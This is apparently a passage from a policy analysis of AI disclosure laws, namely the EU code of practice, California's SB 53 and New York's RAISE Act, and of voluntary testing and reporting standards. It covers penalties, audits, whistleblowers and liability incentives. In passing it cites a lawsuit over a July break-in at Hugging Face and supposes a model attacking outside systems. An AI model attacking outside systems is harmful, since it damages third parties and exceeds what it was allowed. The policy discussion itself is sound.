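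New York's lawmakers weakened the RAISE Act before it took its final form. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The original bill would also have made large developers hire outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither New York's nor California's final law requires this, even though California's expert working group had recommended third-party audits.

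The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as large, so a $1 million fine would be at most about 0.2% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company just above that threshold would be about 3% of revenue, and the gap widens as revenue grows.

Detecting violations is a bigger problem than the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, the state may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The argument is persuasive because an attorney general who reads "the risk is low" in a system card can't tell from the card whether the company's own staff believed it.

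### Does liability encourage candour, vagueness or silence?

The answer here comes from reasoning about incentives, not from data on how developers have changed their wording.

Suppose a developer privately thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If it writes "the model has not crossed the threshold" and an internal message later reveals the 10% estimate, it risks liability under a law against misleading statements. If it writes "we think there is a 10% chance", it is fairly safe in California even if the model turns out to be over the threshold, because the statement was honest and, if the evidence supported it, reasonable. But it is about as safe if it writes "we hold this judgment with some uncertainty". The law therefore discourages false certainty but gives the developer no reason to state a probability instead of a vague caveat.

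Honest mistakes should usually go unpunished too. Anthropic's February rating was wrong but apparently sincere, since the company didn't know about the gap in its classifiers. To pursue a case like that, a regulator would have to argue that it was unreasonable not to check. It seems sensible for the law to press developers to check.

Omissions are harder to judge. A court might well find nothing wrong with Anthropic's public statement about the speed of its research in August, even though the private report expressed less certainty. But a company has a reason to keep the two versions similar if it knows someone may compare them.

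Employees are the most likely to make that comparison. California's SB 53 extends protections for whistleblowers, as Goodwin notes, but New York's legislators removed those in the original RAISE bill, according to MultiState. California's law should therefore encourage more candour than New York's, even though the two have similar rules on what a company may publish.

Lawsuits over a company's conduct could have the opposite effect. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The claim concerns a duty to take care, not whether a system card misled anyone.

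A claim like this can discourage developers from publishing their doubts. If a developer publishes "we cannot rule out that our models will attack outside systems" and a model then does so, the sentence helps to show that the company foresaw the danger, so its lawyers may reasonably advise it to write less. The same sentence would count in the company's favour if it had also acted on the doubt, for example by isolating its test environments. Liability for conduct therefore gives developers a reason to back their stated doubts with safeguards, but cautious lawyers may advise them to leave out even the doubts they have acted on.

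The EU's rules make it riskier for developers to withhold information, because giving the AI Office an incomplete answer is itself an offence. But the rules apply to what developers tell the regulator, so they will probably make developers more candid with it and might make them more guarded in public. Outsiders would benefit only if the AI Office used what it learned to challenge a misleading system card.

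### Voluntary standards

The evaluation standard AEF-1 uses the same figure as the European code, but the passage that miclchen quotes calls it "often necessary" and applies it only to "substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the code but firmer, because "necessary" implies that less would be inadequate. The matching figures make it hard for a developer to argue that three days is normal practice for a new flagship model, but they aren't strong evidence that 20 is correct, because one document may have followed the other.

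STREAM, also from 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. A developer following it reports which version of the model it tested, how it elicited the model's abilities, how uncertain the scores are, and how people did on the same test. The developer also explains how it interprets the results. These disclosures would fill many of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in published test results.

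Readers need the developer's interpretation of a score as much as they need its error bars. A developer might report that a model answered 48% of questions on laboratory procedures correctly, give or take three points, but readers still wouldn't know whether a model with that score could help someone make a weapon.

In a White House accord, AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. This is useful, particularly because neither California nor New York requires outside evaluation. But the pledge doesn't oblige a company to give evaluators four weeks, let them publish what they find, or state how confident it is.

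The table sets out what the instruments require. The last column combines several voluntary sources, including the UK AI Security Institute's advice on retesting.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Voluntary sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it is enforceable | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No fines |
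| Stated uncertainty | Explain assumptions, safety margins and what would undo the judgment; words may replace numbers | Large developers summarise risk assessments; no misleading statements | No misleading statements | STREAM: report uncertainty in test scores |
| Testing time | At least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations | No minimum | No minimum | AEF-1: at least 20 business days often necessary for substantially new systems |
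| Outside review | Required, with two exceptions | Large developers disclose any evaluators' involvement | No audit required | White House accord: pledge to work with evaluators |
| Updates after release | When the justification weakens; at least every six months for top models, with exceptions | New report for a substantially modified model | New report for a substantially modified model | UK AISI: retest after significant changes or when better methods appear |
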